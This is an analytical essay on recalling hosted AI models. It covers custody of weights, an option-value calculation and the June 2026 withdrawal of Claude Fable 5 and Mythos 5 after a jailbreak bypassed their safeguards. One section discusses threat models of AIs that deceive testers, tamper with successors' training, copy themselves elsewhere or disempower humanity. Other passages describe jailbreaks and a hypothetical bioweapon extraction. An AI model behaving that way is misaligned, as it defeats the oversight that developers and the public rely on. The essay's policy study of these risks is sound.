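# Hosted-Only Access and Custody of Weights as a Power to Recall AI Models

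## Hosted models, weights and who holds them

Developers release large AI models in two main ways. Some keep the model on computers they control and let people send requests to it through an app such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Others publish the model as a file that anyone can download. Recalling a model means withdrawing it from some or all of its users after release, or changing it for them. Developers can do this only with models whose files they have not published. How useful this power is depends on how many copies of the model exist, who runs them, and how soon somebody else can build an equally capable model.

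### What a user of a hosted model receives

The file consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The developer sets them during training by running enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. RAND, an American research institute that studies how to protect models from theft, counts all the learnable parameters that training produces as weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

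Having enough hardware can be a demanding condition. Meta's published model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. They fit on an ordinary external disk, but running the model requires loading them all into the fast memory of specialised chips. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of that memory, so the weights alone need eleven H100s. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that the longest inputs require a twelfth, and put the price of the chips at $300,000 or more, excluding servers. Storing the weights less precisely reduces the cost to about $200,000. A medium-sized company can afford that, and people who cannot buy the chips can rent them.

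Someone using hosted access sees none of this machinery, and only their request and the reply cross the network. The user's text goes to the operator's servers with a login or key that identifies the account. The servers check the account, perhaps screen the text with a filter, and pass it to a copy of the model already in memory. The chips compute the reply one fragment at a time, with another pass through the weights for each fragment. The servers may screen and record the reply before sending it back.

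Every answer requires a new computation on the operator's machines, so the operator can stop providing answers. It can also block one account or all of them, tighten the filters, or load different weights under the same product name. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues list unannounced model changes among the risks of APIs.

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains that developers who publish a model's weights cannot rescind access to them or moderate their use. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can remove a file, but people who already have it can share it elsewhere. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server to close. NTIA accepts that legal pressure could still have some effect on very large or heavily used models,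 since these tend to run in commercial data centres.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI first faced this problem with GPT-2, a text-writing model. It announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and said it would publish only a much smaller version for fear of malicious use. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the stages of the release: a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion nine months after the announcement.

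Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse, and outside partners studied the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the output. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down 6.72, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse by then. But a staged release allows caution only before each step. If the monitoring had found something alarming in June, OpenAI could have held back the larger models, but it could have done nothing about the two it had already published.

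When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and offered access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave commercial reasons for this and cited the expense of running so large a model. It also gave a reason that bears directly on recall, which was that it could not predict what people would do with GPT-3, and an API would let it widen access gradually and adjust that access if harmful uses appeared. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live and said it would cut off uses such as harassment and spam.

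Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named this arrangement "structured access" and developed a theory of it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as constructing "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying the system or building another like it. The theory rests on the observation that weights are both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use on the right computer. Publishing the weights gives people both, while a hosted service lets them use the tool within limits and withholds the information.

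Shevlane thinks a developer could not get the same result by publishing only part of the information, because any amount of know-how that is enough for a technology's good uses is also enough for its bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

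Shevlane prefers delivering AI models from the cloud, on computers the user does not possess, because the developer can then keep changing the controls after release and revoke a capability that turns out to be unsafe. The user also has no local copy to tamper with. Shevlane reasons from how software works, with GPT-3 as an early example, and does not measure how well recalls work in practice.

An objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in companies with something to sell. Shevlane replies that open publication spreads less power than people suppose. Users can do as they please with a published model, but they have no say over what others do with it, and those who are already powerful may gain the most. An employer, for example, can make more use of surveillance software than an employee can. Giving people a real share in the decisions would require governments or independent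 bodies to set the terms of access. That seems right, but it concedes much of the objection, because where no such body exists, the developer alone decides whom to cut off.

Developers have more options than publishing or hosting a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an app or website, access through an API, downloadable weights, and fully open release that includes training data and code. At several of these levels, a developer can also limit access to selected users. The paper orders the levels by how much outsiders receive, but for recall it is more useful to order them by who controls the machines that run the model.

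### Degrees of custody

Custody of a model means actual control over every stored copy of its weights and over the machines that run them. A developer can have full, partial or no custody.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Who can see its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| A cloud partner's platform | The partner, on its own decision or at the developer's request | The partner, with new versions from the developer | The partner; the developer only if the partner shares records |
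| A sealed appliance at the customer's site | The customer; the developer too, if the software needs a licence that expires | The developer, if the customer lets updates in | The customer |
| An air-gapped government network | The government operator | The operator, with versions the developer hands over | The operator |
| Open weights | Each holder, for that holder's copy | Each holder | Each holder |

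A developer that runs a model on its own servers can act against a single group of users. OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI was defending its own business model, but the technical point is sound. OpenAI did not say whether the hackers then switched to another model.

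When a model is sold through a cloud partner, its developer may not run the machines that host it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells them in two ways through AWS, Amazon's cloud business. One is Bedrock, AWS's own platform for AI models. *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Anthropic's guide for customers, says that Anthropic staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs the models there, and that Amazon sets the criteria for access to each model. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* likewise says that model developers cannot get into the accounts where AWS deploys their models. To use some developers' models, customers must permit human review of what they send and receive, but AWS says it does not currently share that content with the developers.

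The second route is the Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic operates the service itself and AWS handles login and billing. A customer might still choose Bedrock, which Anthropic says in *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* suits companies with strict rules about the region where their data stays. Microsoft's platform, Foundry, resembles the second route. Karnam Venkata Rajeswari (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, told a customer that Anthropic runs the Claude models in Foundry on its own infrastructure, while Microsoft supplies identity checks, billing and API management.

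Anthropic can therefore stop Claude on the Claude Platform on its own, but on Bedrock it needs Amazon to act. The companies' descriptions of normal operation establish whose action is needed, but not how fast a partner would act in an emergency or what it would do if it disagreed.

The developer loses further control once a copy runs on the customer's premises, even inside a sealed appliance built to keep its owner away from the weights. The tools Shevlane lists are licence keys that expire, encrypted weights that work only with a secret key, and hardware that is difficult to open. A time-limited licence would in theory let the developer revoke the software, but Shevlane calls the whole effort "an uphill struggle" and notes that the developer cannot directly monitor use. On an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the developer or the internet, nobody outside can send an order to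 stop.

According to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the developer of a closed model can update safety filters, revoke API access, monitor use, or shut the system down. The developer loses all of these controls when it publishes the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that open models spread irreversibly, but also that they distribute power, reduce single points of failure, and are easier for safety researchers to study.

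### Access, copies and ability

People who talk about recalling a model may want to end access to it, obtain the stored copies, or make the ability itself unavailable again. Hosting helps much more with some of these aims than with others.

Hosting a model is most useful for controlling access, because the developer can close the service to everyone, and most users could never have run the weights themselves. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that research should look beyond release to access. Whether people can use a model depends on computing resources, how easy the software is to use, and whether the model does what they need, for instance in their own language. By that standard, a closed model with a chat window can be far more accessible than an open one. In a talk on the paper, Solaiman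 cited an attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025 after working on the plan with ChatGPT, and attributed this to how easily a non-technical person can use such a system. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, is free to download but too expensive for many researchers to run. Cost is a weaker safeguard when the model is small, and some reduced versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, run on a personal computer.

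Hosting gives only partial control over the stored copies. Closing a service does not erase the weights, and the developer can vouch only for copies on its own machines. A partner controls the copies on its own platform, and there may be others the developer does not know about. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman's 2023 paper, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. From then on, shutting down the service would not have taken the model away from anyone who had the file.

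Hosting a model gives its developer no control over whether others can build one with the same abilities. While OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated it. Connor Leahy, in Munich, decided against publishing his model after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI had kept its own weights secure throughout. When it released the full model, it acknowledged that motivated groups can replicate language models without any release.

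Those students needed data, computing power and knowledge of the method. RAND (2026) has since extended its work on securing weights to protecting algorithms, which a rival can use to train its own model without the original weights. Shevlane's controls on reproduction, such as a cap on how many queries a customer may send, can slow people who try to train a copy from a model's answers. They do not hinder a competent team that starts from scratch, and once that team offers its model to the public, recalling the first developer's model no longer keeps the ability from anyone.

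## When the ability to withdraw a model is worth having

When a developer offers a model only through hosted access, outsiders cannot freely study or adapt it, and the developer has to pay for the computers that serve it. The power to recall the model is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs these drawbacks. That depends on what the developer learns after release and what it can still do in response. Economists worked out the underlying logic in the 1970s while thinking about forests.

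### Irreversible choices

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied irreversible decisions. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. If the government left the forests standing, it could still build the road later, but it could not recover a forest it had cleared. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average make too many irreversible decisions, even if they are not averse to risk.

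Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A landowner can develop the land now or leave it alone, and learns at the start of the second period how valuable each choice would be. K is the second-period benefit of keeping the land as it is, and D is the benefit of developing it. An owner who waits to choose can expect E[max(K, D)], the average of whichever turns out better, while one who must choose in advance can expect only max(E[K], E[D]), the better of the two averages. The difference is the option value, which is never negative because an owner who waits can still make the choice they would have made in advance.

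The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example. Keeping a forest permanently yields 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it for farmland yields 140 either way. An owner who waits can get 320 if the information is there and 140 if it is not.

Waiting is useful only if the owner learns something and is free to act on it. As Fisher explains, neither has value without the other. Delay can also do damage. The OECD mentions global warming, which continues while governments wait for better science.

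Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, like clearing the forest, whereas a developer that hosts the model can still publish or withdraw it later. But two differences from the forest case make the ability to recall a model less valuable. First, a hosted model is already in use and can do damage before anyone learns of a flaw, while a standing forest harms nobody, so hosting is closer to the global-warming case. Second, a rival developer can release much the same model, while only the government could clear the forests around Paris.

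Option value can also be small. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. The preference for flexibility also doesn't hold in every case, but according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it does hold when information is worth more to people who have more freedom to respond. That condition seems reasonable for recall, since a warning is worth more to a developer that can act on it.

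### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that an open release of a model brings 100 units of benefit and a hosted release brings 90. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw, which would do 300 units of harm, 100 of them before anyone notices.

Open release is worth 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 70, since nobody can take the weights back. With hosting, the developer can recall the model and prevent some share f of the 200 in harm still to come, so hosting is worth 90 − 0.1 × (300 − 200f) = 60 + 20f. That value ranges from 60 if the recall prevents none of the remaining harm to 80 if it prevents all of it. Hosting is worth more than open release only if the recall prevents more than half of the remaining harm (f > 0.5).

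The ability to respond to bad news is worth 20f here, but a developer deciding how to release a model needs the net gain from choosing hosting over open release, which is 20f − 10. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, draws the same distinction between the value of learning once one has an option and the net value of keeping that option.

More generally, f has to exceed the benefit lost by hosting divided by the expected harm still to come, here 10 ÷ (0.1 × 200), or 0.5. If the flaw could do 2,000 of harm after its discovery instead of 200, the threshold would fall to 0.05, and even a poor recall would be worth having. Late discovery raises the threshold. If 200 of the original 300 of harm happened before anyone noticed the flaw, the threshold would be 1, and a perfect recall would only break even.

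f is the product of three factors. The first is reach, the share of the remaining harm that comes from copies the developer can stop. The second is use, the likelihood that the developer acts in time. The third is the share of the harm for which people have no substitute, because no other available model can do what the withdrawn one did. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, f is about 0.43 and hosting is worth 68.6, slightly less than open release.

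None of the three numbers looks bad, but their product is still too low to favor hosting. Securing every copy would not be enough, because raising reach to 1 brings f only to 0.48. If the developer were certain to act, f would rise to 0.54 and hosting would be the better choice. The real values have to come from cases such as the recall of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and from measurements of how quickly rivals catch up.

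Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent, and they surely aren't. A developer has less reason to withdraw a model when its customers can quickly switch to a rival's. Suppose that half the time there is no substitute and the developer always acts, while the other half of the time substitutes would cause 80% of the harm anyway and the developer acts in 60% of cases. The average chance of acting is still 0.8 and the average share of harm that substitutes wouldn't cause is still 0.6, but f is now 0.504, and hosting comes out slightly ahead.

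The calculation also leaves out the benefits that harmless users lose when a model is withdrawn. If half of hosting's benefits would have come after the flaw was discovered, withdrawing the model loses 45. With a 10% chance of a flaw and an 80% chance that the developer acts, this lowers the value of hosting by another 3.6, to about 65. Developers will also sometimes act on false alarms, and being able to recall models may encourage them to release models earlier, which would raise the 10% chance of a flaw.

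### Corrections short of a shutdown

A developer can make a withdrawal less disruptive by withdrawing less. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes five kinds of measures a developer can take if it discovers a danger after release.

| Kind of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular accounts, or admit only an approved list |
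| Limits on frequency | Cap the requests per hour, or the number of applications that run on the model |
| Limits on abilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account, stop customers from training it further |
| Limits on purposes | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review |

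Developers can combine ways of restricting access. In one hypothetical scenario in the paper, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and users find that AI agents which used to stall after a few minutes can now run without interruption. Opposition forces use them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other controls. Most customers keep some service throughout, which makes the decision to restrict access much easier.

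Milder measures may leave some of the danger in place. Training a model to refuse certain requests steers it away from dangerous outputs, but O'Brien and colleagues note that it does not remove the ability to produce them.

Their procedure for using these tools has four stages adapted from cybersecurity. During preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, decides which events will trigger which response and who can order it, and arranges fallbacks for customers. It then monitors the model's use and outside sources such as news reports. If something serious turns up, the developer carries out the correction and alerts customers and the authorities. During recovery, it repairs the model, restores service and revises its plans based on what happened.

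Most of this advice concerns whether a developer will use its power to withdraw a model. A shutdown can break customers' applications and drive customers to competitors, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts to establish in advance that the developer may impose corrections. They note that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta shut down its science model Galactica after three days. Few customers depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model once many others have built on it.

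An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) found no clear and detailed plans of this sort in the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic had promised to develop procedures for incidents such as severe jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its safeguards), but its policy did not describe those procedures.

More recent work puts greater weight on decisions that developers make before an emergency. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) say they are more interested in preventing emergencies than in responding to them. China's emergency law has four phases, much like the stages above, and their proposals concentrate on prevention and monitoring. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities at set intervals and commit in advance to particular safeguards if a model crossed a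 threshold. In terms of the calculation, a prior commitment should make a developer more likely to act, and regular tests might reveal a flaw before it has done 100 units of harm, but neither addresses the problem of substitutes.

Zhang and colleagues also compare deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Such reports help a government learn of a danger, but the model stays available until somebody withdraws it.

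### The first critical try

Developers may not have time to recall a model. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that people will have to align AI, meaning give it goals that are safe for humans, on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence. If they fail, he says, the AI kills everyone and nobody gets to try again. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems beforehand, but Yudkowsky expects many of the problems to appear only in stronger ones. An AI that can deceive its developers, for example, might behave well until it is sure of winning.

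If Yudkowsky is right, all the harm in the calculation comes before anyone can respond, so the option to withdraw the model is worth nothing. He is also pessimistic about substitutes, and reckons that five other developers will be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining that ability.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that there is a first critical try but argues that researchers can learn useful things before it, for instance by studying deception in systems too weak to do much damage. He also thinks it very unlikely that a single failure would rapidly lead to doom. He expects that before an AI could decisively overpower humanity, earlier systems will have either killed people in more mundane ways or transformed research. Still, he thinks companies can probably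 build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time, and he sees a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a critical try as the point at which AIs could disempower humanity if they chose to. A single AI might be able to do this alone, or several might do it by coordinating. Many AIs might also seize power without coordinating, over a short period or a long one. Recall is most useful when these uncoordinated attempts are spread over a long period. If one AI escapes from its developer six months before another does, people have time to contain it and to withdraw or correct similar models. If a single AI could disempower humanity alone, its developer would have to withdraw it before it tried.

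Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in conditions that are safer but similar enough. The main dispute is whether this is possible with AI. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an online discussion of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes an analogy from the book's supporting material. In it, someone tests whether a colleague would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. His good behaviour there would show little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could still beat him up.

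One participant replies that AIs are gradually getting real responsibilities, and that a series of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The participant expects many visible and increasingly large failures, although people might explain them away. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also relies on small steps, since each generation of AI has to align only a slightly more capable successor. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* bases a strategy on a similar hope and gives top priority to safeguards that catch and correct a misaligned model after a developer has built or released it. Recall could be one of those corrections, but it only helps if people can see the failures and the developer doesn't explain them away.

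According to the reassessment debated in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, there had been no sharp jump in abilities of the kind Yudkowsky expected by April 2026. A critic replied that danger need not grow as steadily as ability does. Several generations of models could pass their safety tests before one that was only slightly better deceived the testers. Once in use inside the company, that model could tamper with the training of later models and copy itself elsewhere. This is a good point and a problem for recall, because the model would do its damage before any public release and leave a copy that its developer could not reach. Experience with weaker models is a reason to expect visible failures, but it cannot rule out such a case.

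### Which failures recall can answer

Recall works best against harm that builds up slowly, is visible in the developer's records and depends on hosted copies. Tech Policy Press describes a hypothetical group of hackers who use a hosted model for phishing and attacks on industrial control systems. The developer blocks their accounts if it can identify them, and otherwise restricts the service to customers it has vetted. Cutting the hackers off limits the harm if they need new answers from the model to continue and have no other model that is good enough.

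The ability to withdraw a model is less useful when its flaws are hidden. If a model has been adding subtle security holes to the software it writes for customers, its developer can withdraw it but has no reason to until someone finds them. The OECD chapter's warning that delay gains nothing if it does not resolve the ignorance applies here. Once someone finds the holes, withdrawing the model will prevent new ones, but customers will still have to repair the software they already have. For failures like this, a developer may gain more from better tests and monitoring than from a faster way to shut the model down.

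When a model fails suddenly, a single answer may be enough to cause harm. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, people trick a hosted model called Model C into describing a process for developing airborne rabies. The developer can withdraw the model to stop it from giving the instructions to anyone else, but can't take them back from people who already have them.

In that scenario, the weights of another company's model have leaked, and people are using it to devise attacks on Model C's filters. Model C's developer blocks the accounts it catches but cannot repair the filters fast enough. It considers serving only approved customers, then decides that the attackers could use the leaked model to break into those accounts too. So it withdraws Model C from everybody, although Model C's weights never left its control. It restores the service after training its defences against a copy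 of the leaked model, which remains in circulation.

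## The recall of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government forced it to withdraw both. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced available). Unlike Tay and Galactica, Fable 5 was a commercial product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

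Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing security flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to stop people from using it to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

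### From launch to shutdown

Amazon, a cloud partner of Anthropic and one of its largest investors, had its researchers test Fable 5 in the first days after release. They found a way past the safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon notified Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

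Officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. At about 1 pm Eastern time, they phoned the company and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they did not describe. Anthropic left the models running, and the written order arrived at 5:21 pm.

Simon Willison, a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. His log, published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), shows that the model last replied just before 9:58 pm. At 9:59 the script received an error message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The shutdown therefore came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the written order and almost nine hours after the phone call. Some later accounts attach the 90-minute deadline to the written order, which makes Anthropic's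 compliance look faster than it was.

These hours were probably due more to the dispute than to the engineering, since Anthropic's leaders were still arguing with officials that afternoon. Willison's log covers only one account on Anthropic's own API, so it can't show when each cloud partner stopped serving the model. Still, the log is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a widely used model within an evening, fast enough to interrupt a long hacking campaign.

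No attack was known to be under way, and Anthropic said that none of the jailbreaks disclosed to it had led to a harmful result. The episode therefore shows how quickly a company responded to an order it disputed. A company that discovered a catastrophe in its own records might move much faster, or it might hesitate for fear of losing customers or being wrong.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act voluntarily. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic asked for more information because the Commerce Department's own tests of Fable had raised no significant concerns. Both accounts may be accurate. Either way, Anthropic was technically able to withdraw the models at any time that day but did so only under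 threat of penalties.

### From a nationality rule to a worldwide shutdown

According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever located. The order did not tell the company to shut anything down. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations not incorporated there. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a French engineer in California and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

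To cut off only these people, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check this in real time. It was already keeping the model from foreign adversaries, but blocking a country does not identify foreigners living in the United States. Since the order took effect immediately, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

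Anthropic had found a narrower request much easier to meet a few weeks earlier. The government asked it to remove one global telecommunications company from the list of organisations using Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. Anthropic knew which organisation to remove, but in June that kind of knowledge was not enough to keep Mythos 5 running, because approved American companies also employ foreigners. When the government later restored access for some organisations, its letter had to exempt their foreign employees explicitly.

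A developer that hosts a model can limit a recall to certain users only by characteristics it can observe. It can block an account, an organisation or perhaps a country, but it needs identity checks to exclude people by nationality. The checks would have to be in place before an emergency, and they would burden every user in the meantime.

The shutdown also cut off people doing useful work with the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries lost some of their ability to defend their computer systems, and that some European lawmakers objected to Washington's power to cut them off. Businesses had to find and redirect internal tools and sales platforms that sent requests to Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig warned that some of these systems might have switched to the newest model automatically, so a company could depend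 on Fable 5 without having chosen it.

Anthropic reduced the disruption by keeping its other models available. Fable 5 had also been on the market for less than four days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that banks or hospitals had used for a year would be harder, so this recall does not settle O'Brien and colleagues' concern about that kind of dependence.

### How much danger the recall removed

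Lutnick based his letter on the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He did not give the facts behind this concern. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon to operate, and portrayed the order as a reluctant last resort. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026).

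Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It did not think any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The company argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new frontier models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

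Independent experts mostly supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and five older Claude models, one of which was the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

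Kimi K2.7 most limited the value of recalling Fable 5. The US government could conceivably have ordered OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.5 too, but Kimi's weights were already public. People could therefore still get the behaviour described in Amazon's report from Kimi, so withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost none of the harm from that behaviour, however quickly and completely Anthropic did it.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and it chose which models to test. Reproducing one demonstration is also much easier than matching everything Fable 5 can do. In a letter published on June 18 by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether his department had judged all models by the same standard. An administration official had already told Axios that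 other models were below the level of Mythos, the level at which the government saw a threat.

The official and Anthropic could both be right, because they were talking about different abilities. Anthropic was describing what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do, while the official was worried about what the underlying model could do if someone removed its safeguards altogether. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It also expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. If that had happened to Fable 5 in June, an attacker who lost access in a recall would have found Kimi K2.7 a poor substitute, so the recall could have prevented a great deal of harm.

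This is the better argument for the government's decision, but the public evidence for it is thin. Amazon's narrow bypass does not show that a universal one was close. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) observes that a ban on all foreign access would have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that the existing safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disagreed about.

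Politics may also have contributed, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners when it came out on June 26, so officials were evidently worried about more than one company.

### Repairing the model while it was off

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within days. Co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Meanwhile, the company worked on the safeguards.

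The repair it describes was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches something harmless. Anthropic says Amazon's finding fell in or near that margin.

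The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. The classifier also causes more false alarms in Fable 5 during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, which the classifier was built to catch, and does not measure how well it would block unreported techniques.

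Anthropic could have replaced the filter without withdrawing Fable 5, and Sacks's account suggests that the government would have accepted a fix made promptly. The withdrawal prevented people from using the jailbreak while the new filter was being prepared. Hosting also meant that every returning user got the new filter and nobody could keep running the old version.

The models were off for more than two weeks, but that isn't a measure of how long the repair took. Anthropic gives no separate figure for training the classifier, and much of the time went on negotiation. Access returned in stages:

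| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to the evening of June 12 | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to June 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to June 30 | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | Users worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with cloud partners to follow | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other Glasswing partners |

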